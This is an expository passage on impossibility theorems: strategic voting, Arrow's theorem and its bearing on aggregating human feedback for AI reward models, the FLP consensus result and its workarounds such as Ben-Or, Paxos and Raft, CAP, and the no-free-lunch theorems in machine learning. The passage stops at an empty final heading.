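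The voter who moved B to the bottom preferred A, and got A elected by misreporting one preference. Borda reportedly answered such complaints by saying that his method was meant for honest people. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that other methods have the same weakness. Suppose a rule accepts any rankings and always picks one winner, and at least three options can win. Then either the rule is a dictatorship or some voter can sometimes gain by lying.

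This result helped to shape mechanism design, in which economists choose a desired outcome and look for rules that will produce it among self-interested people. A National Academy of Sciences memoir of Arrow lists private information that people have no incentive to reveal among the complications researchers studied in the half century after his theorem. Gibbard's paper contained an early version of the revelation principle, which mechanism designers use constantly. If a rule gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, a designer can build a second rule that takes people's reported preferences and applies those strategies for them. Nobody gains by lying under the second rule, so the designer needs to consider only rules that give people no reason to lie.

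The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that such a search will fail unless the designer can assume something about people's preferences. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that single-peaked preferences are enough. If the flatmates set the thermostat to the median of their stated favourites, the one who wants 22 degrees gains nothing by asking for 30. Payments can also help. In the auction William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is always best, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. The later theorem doesn't rule this out because Vickrey's analysis assumes that bidders care only about what they get and pay.

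Computer scientists looked for another defence against strategic voting in computational difficulty. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that under some voting rules, finding a false ballot that helps the voter is at least as hard as 3-SAT. This makes manipulation intractable if P ≠ NP, but only in the worst case, so many actual elections under such a rule may still be easy to manipulate.

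### Riker's case against the will of the people

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker argued that Arrow's theorem makes the idea of the will of the people incoherent. The result of a vote depends on the voting rule as well as on what people want. Suppose 34% of voters rank three candidates XYZ, 33% rank them YZX and 33% rank them ZYX. If each voter votes only for their first choice, X wins, even though 66% rank X last and Y beats both rivals in head-to-head votes. Riker also thought that politicians exploit cycles by controlling the agenda and raising new issues. In his view, elections can at most let voters remove officials they dislike.

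Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles and manipulation are too rare and too easily remedied to support this conclusion. He examined the historical cases that Riker and others had cited as examples of cycles, including the politics that led to the American Civil War, and argued that almost all of them rested on factual mistakes.

Mackie is right that the theorem does not show how often methods based on rankings fail. With three voters and three options, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings produce a cycle. If all rankings are equally likely, cycles become more common as voters and options are added, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Riker read too much into the theorem if he took it to show that no election can express what voters want. His point about the choice of rule is stronger, because the two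 methods disagree in the example above even though it contains no cycle.

### A new field and the loss to an older one

The encyclopedia entry *Arrow, Kenneth Joseph (born 1921)* credits the theorem with creating the field of social choice theory. Condorcet, Borda, Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) and Black had already examined the properties of particular voting methods, but Arrow started from the properties and asked which methods have them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach is now more influential than the theorem itself. It has also produced positive results, such as Kenneth May's 1952 proof that, for two options, majority rule is the only method that accepts all votes, treats voters equally, treats options equally and responds in the right direction when voters change their minds.

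Arrow's theorem posed a greater threat to welfare economics, an existing field that studies which policies make society better off. Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 had described a "social welfare function" that ranks states of society from people's ordinal preferences. Defenders of their approach denied that Arrow had refuted it. Ian Little argued in 1952 that if tastes change, we need a new ranking, but that it need not be related to the old one in any particular way. He was therefore rejecting Arrow's independence condition, which links the group's rankings under different sets of preferences.

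In 1976 other economists proved versions of the theorem for a single set of preferences. They assumed that if each person ranks two pairs of options the same way, the group must too. Samuelson ridiculed the assumption. If everyone simply wants more for themselves, the group would have to judge taking from the rich to give to the poor the same way as taking from the poor to give to the rich.

His objection is convincing, but in making it he concedes that a social ranking needs ethical judgments that people's own rankings don't supply. Welfare economists lost hope of doing without them. They still aimed to evaluate policies by how they affect people, and in 1970 Sen showed what they could do if they stopped restricting themselves to rankings. Arrow's theorem redirected welfare economics and largely founded social choice theory.

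### Combining human feedback for AI

Developers of AI systems also have to combine conflicting preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses from a language model. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$, and train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers $y$ to $z$ is

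$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}.$$

This treats disagreement as noise around a single correct answer. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should instead use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers.

Developers were already using a voting rule without having chosen it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count if it can give each response its own score and is trained on every comparison. This is because, at the best fit, the share of comparisons the model predicts a response will win equals the share it actually wins, and responses with higher scores have higher predicted shares.

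Reward models therefore violate independence, as the Borda count does. Suppose three of five people prefer response X to response Y. Adding Y\*, a slightly worse paraphrase of Y, leads three people to rank the responses X, Y, Y\* and two to rank them Y, Y\*, X. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, X gets 11 points and Y gets 12, so adding the paraphrase has made Y the winner. Language models produce many near-duplicates of this kind. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues found that giving less weight to responses with close neighbours is a remedy, but it requires someone to choose a measure of closeness.

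In real reward models, the scores cannot be set independently, and this causes a worse problem. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that the standard method of fitting the weights can violate two conditions, as can any of a broad class of similar methods. The first is unanimity, which is essentially Arrow's weak Pareto condition. The second is that the model's ranking must match the majority's preference on every pair of responses whenever some set of weights would produce such a ranking.

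A small example with two features shows how both can fail:

| Response | Detail | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A\* | 2 | 0.99 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Four people all value politeness. Three of them also like detail and rank the responses A, A\*, B, C. The fourth dislikes detail and ranks them C, B, A, A\*. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all their comparisons gives detail a weight of about 0.81 and politeness a weight of about −0.21. The model therefore scores A\* slightly above A, although all four people prefer A.

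Every comparison except A against A\* splits three to one, and each such split on its own would call for a gap of $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ between the two scores. The gaps cannot all be equal, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. B is compared with two responses above it, A and A\*, but only one below it, C, so the best compromise places B nearer to C. With these features, placing B there requires a negative weight on politeness. The unanimous preference for A over A\* has almost no influence because the two responses are so similar. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Ge and colleagues' proof also relies on a nearly identical pair.

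The same paper contains a workaround, a rule that satisfies both conditions. The rule respects every unanimous preference and otherwise favours responses that win many majority contests, as far as a weighted sum of features allows. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm designed to be easier to implement, which reduces the number of violations but does not eliminate them. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the problem in a metric setting, where distances give the options a structure that classical social choice does not use.

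Some of the older ways around Arrow's theorem also work here, such as collecting more information. If each person makes only one comparison, an evenly split result could mean that nobody cares or that two camps feel strongly. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough, under mild assumptions, to tell these cases apart.

Another approach is to stop requiring a ranking. A *maximal lottery* picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other response or lottery beats it in a majority vote on average. In Condorcet's cycle, it gives each option a one-third chance. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery without first fitting a reward model. In the worst case, this method loses less of people's average welfare than the Borda count does, and no method that uses only one comparison per person can guarantee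 a substantially better result. However, the model may answer the same question differently each time.

Developers also have to generalize from the few people and questions they can sample. Tianyi Qiu's *Representative Social Choice* (2024) treats this as a statistical learning problem and proves impossibility theorems like Arrow's for it. None of these theorems rules out training on human feedback, though Peter Eckersley used related ones in 2018 to argue against giving AI systems a single fixed objective. A reward model that satisfies the axioms is also not enough for alignment, because a language model trained on it may still violate them.

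## The consensus impossibility result of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1983) and fault-tolerant computing

Computers that work together also have to reach joint decisions. They have no preferences to balance, so often any decision will do as long as they all make the same one. In 1982 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no deterministic method can guarantee a decision if one computer may crash at any moment and messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. They published the theorem, usually called FLP, in March 1983, and by August researchers had a way around it.

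### Three requirements and one crash

Suppose a bank transfer takes money from an account stored on one computer and adds it to an account stored on another. Either both computers must record the transfer or neither must. Database designers call this the commit problem, and it is closely related to a more general one called consensus. Each machine starts with a value, 0 or 1, and the machines must meet three requirements:

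- **Agreement.** No two machines decide on different values.
- **Validity.** If all machines start with the same value, they decide on that value.
- **Termination.** Every machine that does not crash eventually decides.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* assumes that every message eventually arrives, exactly once and undamaged, and that at most one machine crashes. These assumptions make consensus easier, but the system is also asynchronous, meaning that nothing limits how long a message takes or how slowly a machine works, and the machines have no synchronized clocks. A machine waiting for a reply therefore can't tell whether the other machine has crashed or is just slow.

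The theorem covers even a weaker form of consensus, in which only one machine has to decide and validity requires only that 0 and 1 both be possible outcomes. It therefore also applies to the commit problem.

### How to keep a system undecided forever

Suppose some method meets all the requirements. Call the system *undecided* if both outcomes are still possible, depending on the order messages arrive in and whether a machine crashes, and *settled* if only one is.

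At least one starting state must be undecided, meaning that it allows both outcomes. Suppose there are three machines, whose possible starting values include 000, 001, 011 and 111. The first state leads to 0 and the last to 1. If each of the four allowed only one outcome, two neighbours would lead to opposite outcomes, say 001 and 011. These differ only in the second machine's value. If that machine crashes before sending anything, the other two are in the same position in both cases and must make the same decision. So at least one of the two states allows both outcomes.

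The proof next shows that any message can arrive without settling the outcome, provided that other messages may arrive first. Take an undecided system in which a message $m$ is on its way to machine $p$, and suppose that delivering $m$ would settle the outcome no matter which messages arrived before it. Because both outcomes are still possible, delivering $m$ would settle it on 0 at some points and on 1 at others. Some two points with different outcomes must be a single step apart. Say that delivering $m$ now gives 0, but delivering it after one more message, $m'$, gives 1.

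If $m'$ is addressed to a different machine, delivering $m$ and then $m'$ produces the same state as delivering $m'$ and then $m$. But the first order settles the outcome on 0 and the second on 1, which is a contradiction.

So $m'$ must also be addressed to $p$, and the outcome depends on which message $p$ receives first. If $p$ stops responding before it receives either, the other machines must eventually decide without it, because it may have crashed. But $p$ may only be slow. After the others have decided, it could still receive $m$ first, which leads to 0, or $m'$ and then $m$, which leads to 1. Their decision is wrong in one of these cases.

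The proof constructs a run that starts from an undecided state and goes through the machines in turn. Each machine receives its oldest waiting message, after other messages where necessary to keep both outcomes possible. Every message arrives and no machine crashes, yet the machines never decide. The protocol fails because it has to allow for a crash, even if none happens.

The proof shows only that an endless run is possible, and The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* points out that the probability of such a run can be made arbitrarily small. The timing of the crash also matters. Fischer and colleagues described a method that works if a majority of the machines are running at the start and none of them crashes later. They ended their paper by suggesting more realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring termination only with probability 1.

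### Ben-Or's coin flips

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, took the second route by letting machines flip coins. His protocol works for $N$ machines of which up to $t$ may crash, as long as $t$ is less than half of $N$. It proceeds in rounds, and in each round every machine does the following:

1. It sends its current value to all the machines, including itself.
2. It waits for $N-t$ of these values, because the other $t$ may never come. If more than $N/2$ of them are the same, it sends everyone a proposal for that value. Otherwise it sends a blank.
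3. It waits for $N-t$ proposals or blanks. If more than $t$ of them propose a value $v$, it decides $v$. If at least one does, it adopts $v$ for the next round. If all are blank, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

The machines never decide different values. Any two majorities have a machine in common, so all the proposals in a round are for the same value. If one machine decides $v$, it has received at least $t+1$ proposals for $v$. Every other machine misses at most $t$ messages, so it receives at least one of these proposals and starts the next round with $v$, and then they all decide $v$.

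Suppose machines A, B and C start with 0, 0 and 1, and one of them may crash, so each waits for only two messages. If A receives two 0s, it proposes 0. If B and C each receive a 0 and a 1, they send blanks. A may then receive its own proposal and one blank, so it keeps 0, while B and C receive only blanks and flip coins. With probability 1/4 both coins give 0, and every machine decides 0 in the next round.

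The difficult case is an adversary who controls all the delays and can see every past coin flip. Such an adversary could let one machine flip early and then choose the other delays to counteract the result, so it is not enough to consider one round at a time. Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, gave the first full proof for this case, 29 years after the protocol appeared. They considered rounds in pairs and showed that, whatever the adversary does, some lucky results of at most $2N$ flips make all the machines agree. The probability of getting these results is at least $2^{-2N}$, so the probability of still having no decision after $k$ pairs of rounds is at most about

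$$\left(1-2^{-2N}\right)^k,$$

which tends to 0 as $k$ grows. Endless runs still exist, but they have probability 0, like a fair coin that lands tails forever.

However, the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with $N$. Ben-Or showed that it stays constant if $t$ is at most about $\sqrt N$. To see why, suppose 100 machines have all just flipped coins. If up to five may crash, a decision is certain in the next round when at least 56 coins match, which happens about 27% of the time. If up to 40 may crash, at least 91 coins must match, which has a probability of about one in $3\times10^{17}$.

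These figures assume the worst possible delays. In *Distributed Consensus*, Brooker simulated 100,000 runs with five machines, one of which could fail, and found the number of rounds "surprisingly low".

Aguilera and Toueg proved that Ben-Or's protocol can fail if all the machines share one coin instead of each flipping its own. If a third or more of the machines may crash, an adversary can then prevent a decision forever with probability at least 1/2. No protocol of this kind, with or without coins, can tolerate half the machines crashing, because delays could split the machines into two halves, and each half would have to decide alone in case the other had crashed.

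### Agreement always, progress when the network allows

Most systems in use today change the theorem's assumption about timing. Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer worked out this approach, called partial synchrony, in a paper published in full in 1988. In its simplest version, messages may take arbitrarily long at first, but after some unknown moment every delay stays below a fixed limit. Lynch (2025) explains in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* that the three gave priority to agreement and validity. The machines must never violate these, however long the delays, but they only have to decide once the network has been stable for long enough.

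The protocol makes repeated attempts, each led by a coordinator. The coordinator looks for a value that a majority of the machines can accept and asks all the machines to lock it. If a majority do so, the coordinator decides on that value. A machine that has locked one value does not accept another until it learns of a later lock. Suppose three of five machines lock 0, and the coordinator decides on 0 and crashes. The next coordinator also needs a majority, and any three machines include at least one that locked 0, so the new coordinator cannot get 1 accepted.

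Leslie Lamport's Paxos protocol uses the same idea to agree on one command after another, so that many copies of a database carry out the same commands in the same order. Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, does the same job and is meant to be easier to understand. In both, the machines never disagree but may stall. In Paxos, for example, a second would-be leader can win over the first one's majority before the first has finished. The first can then do the same to the second, and so on forever. Engineers make this unlikely with timeouts, and Raft randomizes their length so that rivals rarely start together.

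*Scalable datacenter replication with mostly-synchronous consensus on hardware* (2026) reports that the vast majority of state-of-the-art replication services use variants of Paxos and Raft.

Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg separated timing from the rest of the protocol by giving each machine a failure detector, a component that lists the machines it suspects of having crashed. The detectors can make many mistakes. Consensus is still possible if a majority of the machines survive, every crashed machine eventually comes under permanent suspicion, and, from some point on, no detector suspects one particular working machine. That machine can then lead the others to a decision. In practice, detectors use timeouts, so they work only if the network eventually becomes stable enough. Aguilera and Toueg (2003), in *Failure Detection and Randomization*, combined a detector with coin flips, so that the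 protocol ends quickly when the detector is right and with probability 1 when it is not.

Approximate agreement instead relaxes the requirement that the machines agree exactly. They start with real numbers, such as clock readings, and only have to end with numbers that are close together. Suppose one of three machines may crash. In each round, every machine waits for two values and takes their average. If the values are $a\le b\le c$, the possible averages are $(a+b)/2$, $(a+c)/2$ and $(b+c)/2$, which differ by at most $(c-a)/2$. The spread at least halves every round, so ten rounds reduce it at least a thousandfold, however long messages are delayed. The published protocols also discard extreme values, in case faulty machines send false ones. This works well for clocks but doesn't solve the commit problem, because a bank must record a transfer in full or not at all.

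### How designers of real systems reacted

The theorem surprised Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, recalled that they had guessed a protocol was possible and had alternated between looking for one and trying to prove that none existed. Some leading researchers had trouble believing the result and checked the proof several times.

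The theorem also contradicted what some engineers thought they had achieved. In 2025 Lynch wrote that systems researchers had been designing commit protocols and arguing informally that they were correct, and that the theorem seemed to imply they "must have been wrong". The 1989 account describes one designer who said "of course", because her experience with commit protocols had already led her to expect such a limit, and others who were surprised to learn that their system could not do what they believed it did. The surprised designers continued their project and used the theorem to make their claims more precise.

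In 1989, Lynch described several uses of impossibility results. They show when to stop looking for an algorithm, although she thought most developers would keep trying. She did not consider this obstinate, because developers' goals are flexible and a system that works with high enough probability may be enough. Proving such results also forces researchers to define the problem simply and precisely and to state their assumptions exactly. The results also prompt work on ways around the limit, such as Ben-Or's.

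The FLP paper later won the Dijkstra Prize, a leading award in distributed computing. In the citation, which Lynch reprints, Jennifer Welch and Nir Shavit wrote that the result had motivated systems designers "to clarify their claims" about when their systems work. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, was less impressed by its effect on practice, and twenty-five years after Lynch's 1989 talk he called clear statements of what systems guarantee "something of a hopeful dream". The effect on research is easier to see. The theorem redirected the field within a year, as first Ben-Or gave up determinism and then others gave up pure asynchrony. The paper on partial synchrony won the same prize in 2007.

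### The CAP theorem and "two of three"

Many people read too much into a later theorem about networks. In 2000 Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested that a service with copies of its data on several servers cannot guarantee three properties at once: consistency (every read returns the latest value), availability (every working server answers every request) and partition tolerance (the service keeps working when the network splits into parts that cannot communicate). Seth Gilbert and Lynch proved a version of this in 2002.

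In the main argument, the connection between two servers fails, a customer stores a new value on the first server, and another customer then asks the second server for it. The second server can either return the old value, which violates consistency, or not answer, which violates availability.

The CAP theorem allows a service to be both consistent and available as long as the network works. Partition tolerance is not really optional, because networks sometimes fail whatever the designer chooses. Still, people summed up the theorem as "choose two of three" from consistency, availability and partition tolerance, and some database designers cited it as a reason to give up strong consistency altogether.

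In a 2012 article, Brewer called the formula "always misleading". He pointed out that partitions are rare, that a system can make different choices for different operations, and that consistency and availability come in degrees. His example was a cash machine that loses contact with the bank. It can keep paying out up to a limit, say $200, and the bank can deal with any overdrafts later. In Paxos, by contrast, if the network splits, machines in a group without a majority stop accepting commands until the connection returns.

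Brooker found it "extremely common" for people to take CAP and FLP to mean that distributed consensus is impossible. FLP holds only under its assumptions about timing and determinism, and CAP uses a stronger definition of availability than most services require.

### Asynchronous protocols in 2025 and 2026

For many years, randomized protocols were mainly of theoretical interest because they were slow. Blockchains have changed this because their machines belong to people who may not trust each other, and an attacker who can delay messages can stall a protocol that relies on timeouts. Blockchain protocols also have to tolerate Byzantine failures, in which a machine behaves arbitrarily, even maliciously. This typically requires that fewer than a third of the machines be faulty.

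In one family of such protocols, every machine keeps publishing blocks of transactions, and each block refers to earlier blocks the machine has received. After a few rounds, a shared random coin picks one of the earlier blocks as the leader. If enough machines have already received that block, they accept it together with everything it refers to. An attacker who wants to delay the leader has to guess which block it will be.

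Normally a machine must receive blocks from more than two-thirds of the machines before it starts the next round, so slow connections delay the whole system. Waiting for just over a third would be faster, but *MANTA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker could then arrange the delays so that the machines never accept anything. Its protocol lets machines move on early and add the missing references in later rounds. This reduced delays by roughly 30% to 70% in tests with up to 50 machines.

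Asynchronous protocols still have a drawback. *Not eXactly Byzantine* (Leinweber and Hartenstein, 2025) compared its own asynchronous protocol, which relies on trusted hardware, with two leader-based protocols. The asynchronous protocol processed the most requests in every test, but the leader-based ones were better when quick responses mattered most.

Another recent approach drops the assumption that messages may arrive in the worst possible order. In *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model*, Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues report that some asynchronous protocols have run in production for long periods without a random coin and have not stalled. They attribute this to real delays not being adversarial. If messages arrive in random order, a deterministic protocol can always maintain agreement and reach a decision with probability 1, because an order that allows a decision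 eventually occurs, just as the coin flips in Ben-Or's protocol eventually match.

Kerur, Tennage and colleagues tested protocols under random delays of this kind in *Finding Nemo-Nemo* (2026). Multi-Paxos, the version of Paxos for long series of decisions, lost 25% of its maximum throughput, while their own protocol lost none. But Danezis and colleagues also proved that no deterministic protocol that tolerates a crash can guarantee agreement, validity and a decision in every possible run, even when messages arrive in random order.

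## The no-free-lunch theorems (1996 and 1997) in machine learning and optimization

A learning program needs patterns, and a completely random world has none. David Wolpert published a theorem about this in 1996, and a similar one about optimization with William Macready in 1997. According to these no-free-lunch theorems, every method does equally well on average over all possible problems. This would make general-purpose methods pointless only if all possible problems were equally likely, but some researchers dismissed such methods because of the theorems.

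### Three inputs and eight rules

Suppose an unknown rule gives each of three inputs the label 0 or 1. There are eight possible rules, written 000 to 111, where the digits are the labels of the three inputs in order. A learner sees that the first two inputs have the label 0 and has to predict the third. Only the rules 000 and 001 fit. A learner that continues the pattern and predicts 0 is right only if the rule is 000, and one that predicts 1 is right only if it is 001. Whatever the first two labels are, two rules remain and they disagree about the third label, so every learner predicts it correctly under exactly half of the remaining rules.

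With $n$ inputs and $k$ possible labels, $k^{n-m}$ rules fit what a learner has seen once it knows the labels of $m$ inputs. For any unseen input, each label is correct under $k^{n-m-1}$ of these rules, so any prediction is right under $1/k$ of them.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this, counting errors only on inputs outside the training data. Take the case of two labels without noise. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all rules, and let $\mathrm{err}(A,f)$ be the share of unseen inputs that learner $A$ gets wrong under rule $f$. Then for every learner $A$,

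$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathrm{err}(A,f)=\frac12.$$

The premise that matters is in the average, which gives every rule the same weight.

In cross-validation, a common way of choosing between learners, practitioners hold back part of the training data, train each learner on the rest, and pick the one that makes the fewest errors on the held-back part. The theorem implies that picking the one with the most errors, which Wolpert called anti-cross-validation, does equally well on average over all rules.

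Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, applied the same averaging to search. A search algorithm looks for the highest or lowest value of a function by evaluating it at one point after another, and it can use the values it has seen to choose the next point. For any two algorithms $a$ and $b$,

$$\sum_f P(v\mid f,m,a)=\sum_f P(v\mid f,m,b).$$

Here $f$ runs over all functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values, and $v$ is any sequence of values that an algorithm might find at its first $m$ points. Averaged over all $f$, an algorithm that moves uphill therefore finds a peak no sooner than one that moves downhill. Only distinct points count toward $m$, so the theorem doesn't account for repeat visits or computing time.

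### What the average assumes

If all rules are equally likely, each unseen label is an independent coin flip. Two photographs of a cat that differ in one pixel would be as likely to have different labels as the same label. In 1995 Bharat Rao, Diana Gordon and William Spears called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

Real data rarely look like this, and compression is one way to check. A list of $n$ labels, each 0 or 1, takes $n$ bits to write out, but a shorter program may print it. There are so few short programs that fewer than one list in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than the list itself. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real tables and image collections. Most of the compressed lists were much shorter than the originals,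 even counting the bits needed to store the network.

The search theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions. In 2001 Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed that when all functions in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that rearranging the inputs of any function in the set gives another function in the set. For example, the functions 100, 010 and 001 on three points form such a set, and every algorithm needs two evaluations on average to find the 1. If 001 is removed, the set is no longer closed, and an algorithm that starts with the first two points needs 1.5 evaluations on average, while one that starts with the third needs 2.5.

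Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted the closed sets. With $p$ points and $q$ values, the number of non-empty ones is

$$2^{\binom{p+q-1}{p}}-1\quad\text{out of}\quad 2^{q^p}-1.$$

For three points and two values, this is 15 sets out of 255. For eight points it is 511 out of about $10^{77}$, a share of roughly $4\times10^{-75}$. (The paper gives a far smaller share for this case, which does not fit its own formula.)

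The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it treats all sets of functions as equally likely, just as the theorem does with individual functions. Igel and Toussaint's other argument is better. In most real search problems, neighbouring points have similar values. For example, a set might contain every map of a hilly region on which the height never changes by more than a few metres from one point to the next. Rearranging the points on one of these maps could put a summit beside a valley floor, so the set is not closed under rearrangement, and some algorithms will do better on it than others.

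Igel and Toussaint later allowed functions to have unequal probabilities. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, they proved that all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if each function is as likely as every rearrangement of its values. Almost no probability distribution has this property. But knowing that algorithms perform differently isn't enough to identify the best one.

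Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested a case small enough to check completely, comparing all 24 fixed orders of visiting four points on all 16 functions with values 0 and 1. The results on the full set matched the theorem. When Sroka built new sets by adding and subtracting these functions, some orders were consistently better than others.

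### How researchers reacted

The argument began before the theorems appeared in final form. On a mailing list in December 1995, Hicks (1995) conceded that cross-validation would gain nothing on average over all problems, but pointed out that it would at least reveal the failure, because in a random world the predictions would not correlate with the held-out data.

In optimization, evolutionary algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions by mutation and selection. David Goldberg had argued that they work well on a much wider range of problems than traditional methods, a popular claim that the theorems contradicted. Sroka mentions that William Dembski used the theorems in arguments about intelligent design. In machine learning, according to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often cited the theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm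 exists and that research should focus on specific domains. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. It rules out a learner that beats chance on average over all conceivable problems, but a learner can be general-purpose in the ordinary sense if it works on most of the problems people have.

A milder conclusion was that people should match the algorithm to the problem. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) still cites the theorems as a reason to design algorithms for particular classes of problems. However, John R. Rice had described algorithm selection in 1976, and experience was reason enough to work on it. SATzilla, a program that chooses a solver for each formula, won three gold medals at a 2007 competition for problems like 3-SAT. Its designers started from the observation that different solvers do best on different formulas.

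The learning theorem also encouraged researchers to state a method's *inductive bias*, the assumptions it uses to generalize beyond its training data. Convolutional networks, for example, are built on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image.

Many researchers did not change how they worked in response to the theorems. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) reports that many had concluded that the theorems matter little in practice, because real problems are unlikely to be closed under permutation. The title of *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) expresses the same attitude (metaheuristics are general search strategies such as evolutionary algorithms). Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, complain that many papers would never be published if their authors had to explain how they had escaped the theorems.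 Yet the 1997 paper alone had been cited over 10,000 times by the summer of 2020.

### Learners that take a model as input

Wolpert argued that a learning algorithm has no formal justification unless its users can show that the real distribution of problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reply that Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution first. They also doubt that any probability distribution governs which learning problems arise. They prefer a weaker statement that needs no average: for every learner that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well.

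Their main point is that most standard methods need a model as well as data. The model is a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. Suppose the user supplies all straight lines, and the method picks the one that fits the data best. Learning theorists can prove that, with enough data, this line will probably predict almost as well as the best line in the set. No such proof exists for a method that picks the worst-fitting line. The same reasoning favours cross-validation over anti-cross-validation. These guarantees do not contradict Wolpert's theorem, because even the best line in the set may predict poorly.

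Somebody still has to choose the model. In an example from Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, an unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and a learner sees that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. The obvious guess is $f(x)=x$, which gives $f(0)=0$. But

$$x^3-4x^2-6x+9 \pmod{19}$$

fits all three observations too, and gives $f(0)=9$. The first function belongs to the family of straight lines, which has 361 members. The second belongs to the family of cubics that begin with $x^3-4x^2$, which also has 361. Learning theory recommends a small family because large ones can fit anything, but it gives no reason to prefer the lines.

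Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that each model needs a justification, which may itself need another. They answer that researchers in practice defend specific assumptions about the problem at hand, not a general principle that the world is easy to learn. This is a good description of a statistician working with one dataset. It is less helpful for explaining a language model that handles thousands of kinds of task, because nobody chooses a separate model for each.

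### A shared preference for simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks succeed so broadly because real problems tend to have simple solutions, meaning ones that a short program can describe, and the networks tend to find simple solutions even in fields they were not designed for.

In one experiment they took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per entry, and trained image-recognition networks on the pictures. These networks are designed for images whose neighbouring pixels are related, which was not true here, but they still predicted well. A mathematical bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of this performance.

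Another experiment used number sequences produced by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from $(2+i)\times i$ with $i$ starting at 0. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Training does not explain all of this preference, because untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights also produced simple, repetitive sequences much more often than coin flips would.

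Goldblum and colleagues also challenged the idea that small and large datasets need different learners. GoogLeNet, a small image network, did better than a larger vision transformer on small datasets but worse on a large one. A weighted combination of the two, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, did well on both small and large datasets. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) calls this approach a soft inductive bias, meaning that the learner can represent almost any rule but prefers simple ones that fit the data.

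A preference for simplicity can also do harm. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy clue, such as the grass in pictures of cows. The study adjusted a component of the networks to each dataset and found that a weaker preference for simplicity sometimes gave better results.

Wolpert had already answered arguments of this type in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proofs, not a description of the world, and the 1997 paper had already said that no practitioner's problems are uniformly distributed. He argues that this alone does not favour any algorithm, because all algorithms still perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. He adds that an argument from simplicity just assumes a distribution that favours simple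 rules.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that averaging over distributions repeats the disputed assumption one level up. But Wolpert is right that the structure of the world has to suit the algorithm, and Goldblum and colleagues' experiments are valuable because they identify a kind of structure that does. Their evidence comes from datasets people have already collected, and extending it to the next dataset is itself learning from experience.

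### Learning the bias from experience

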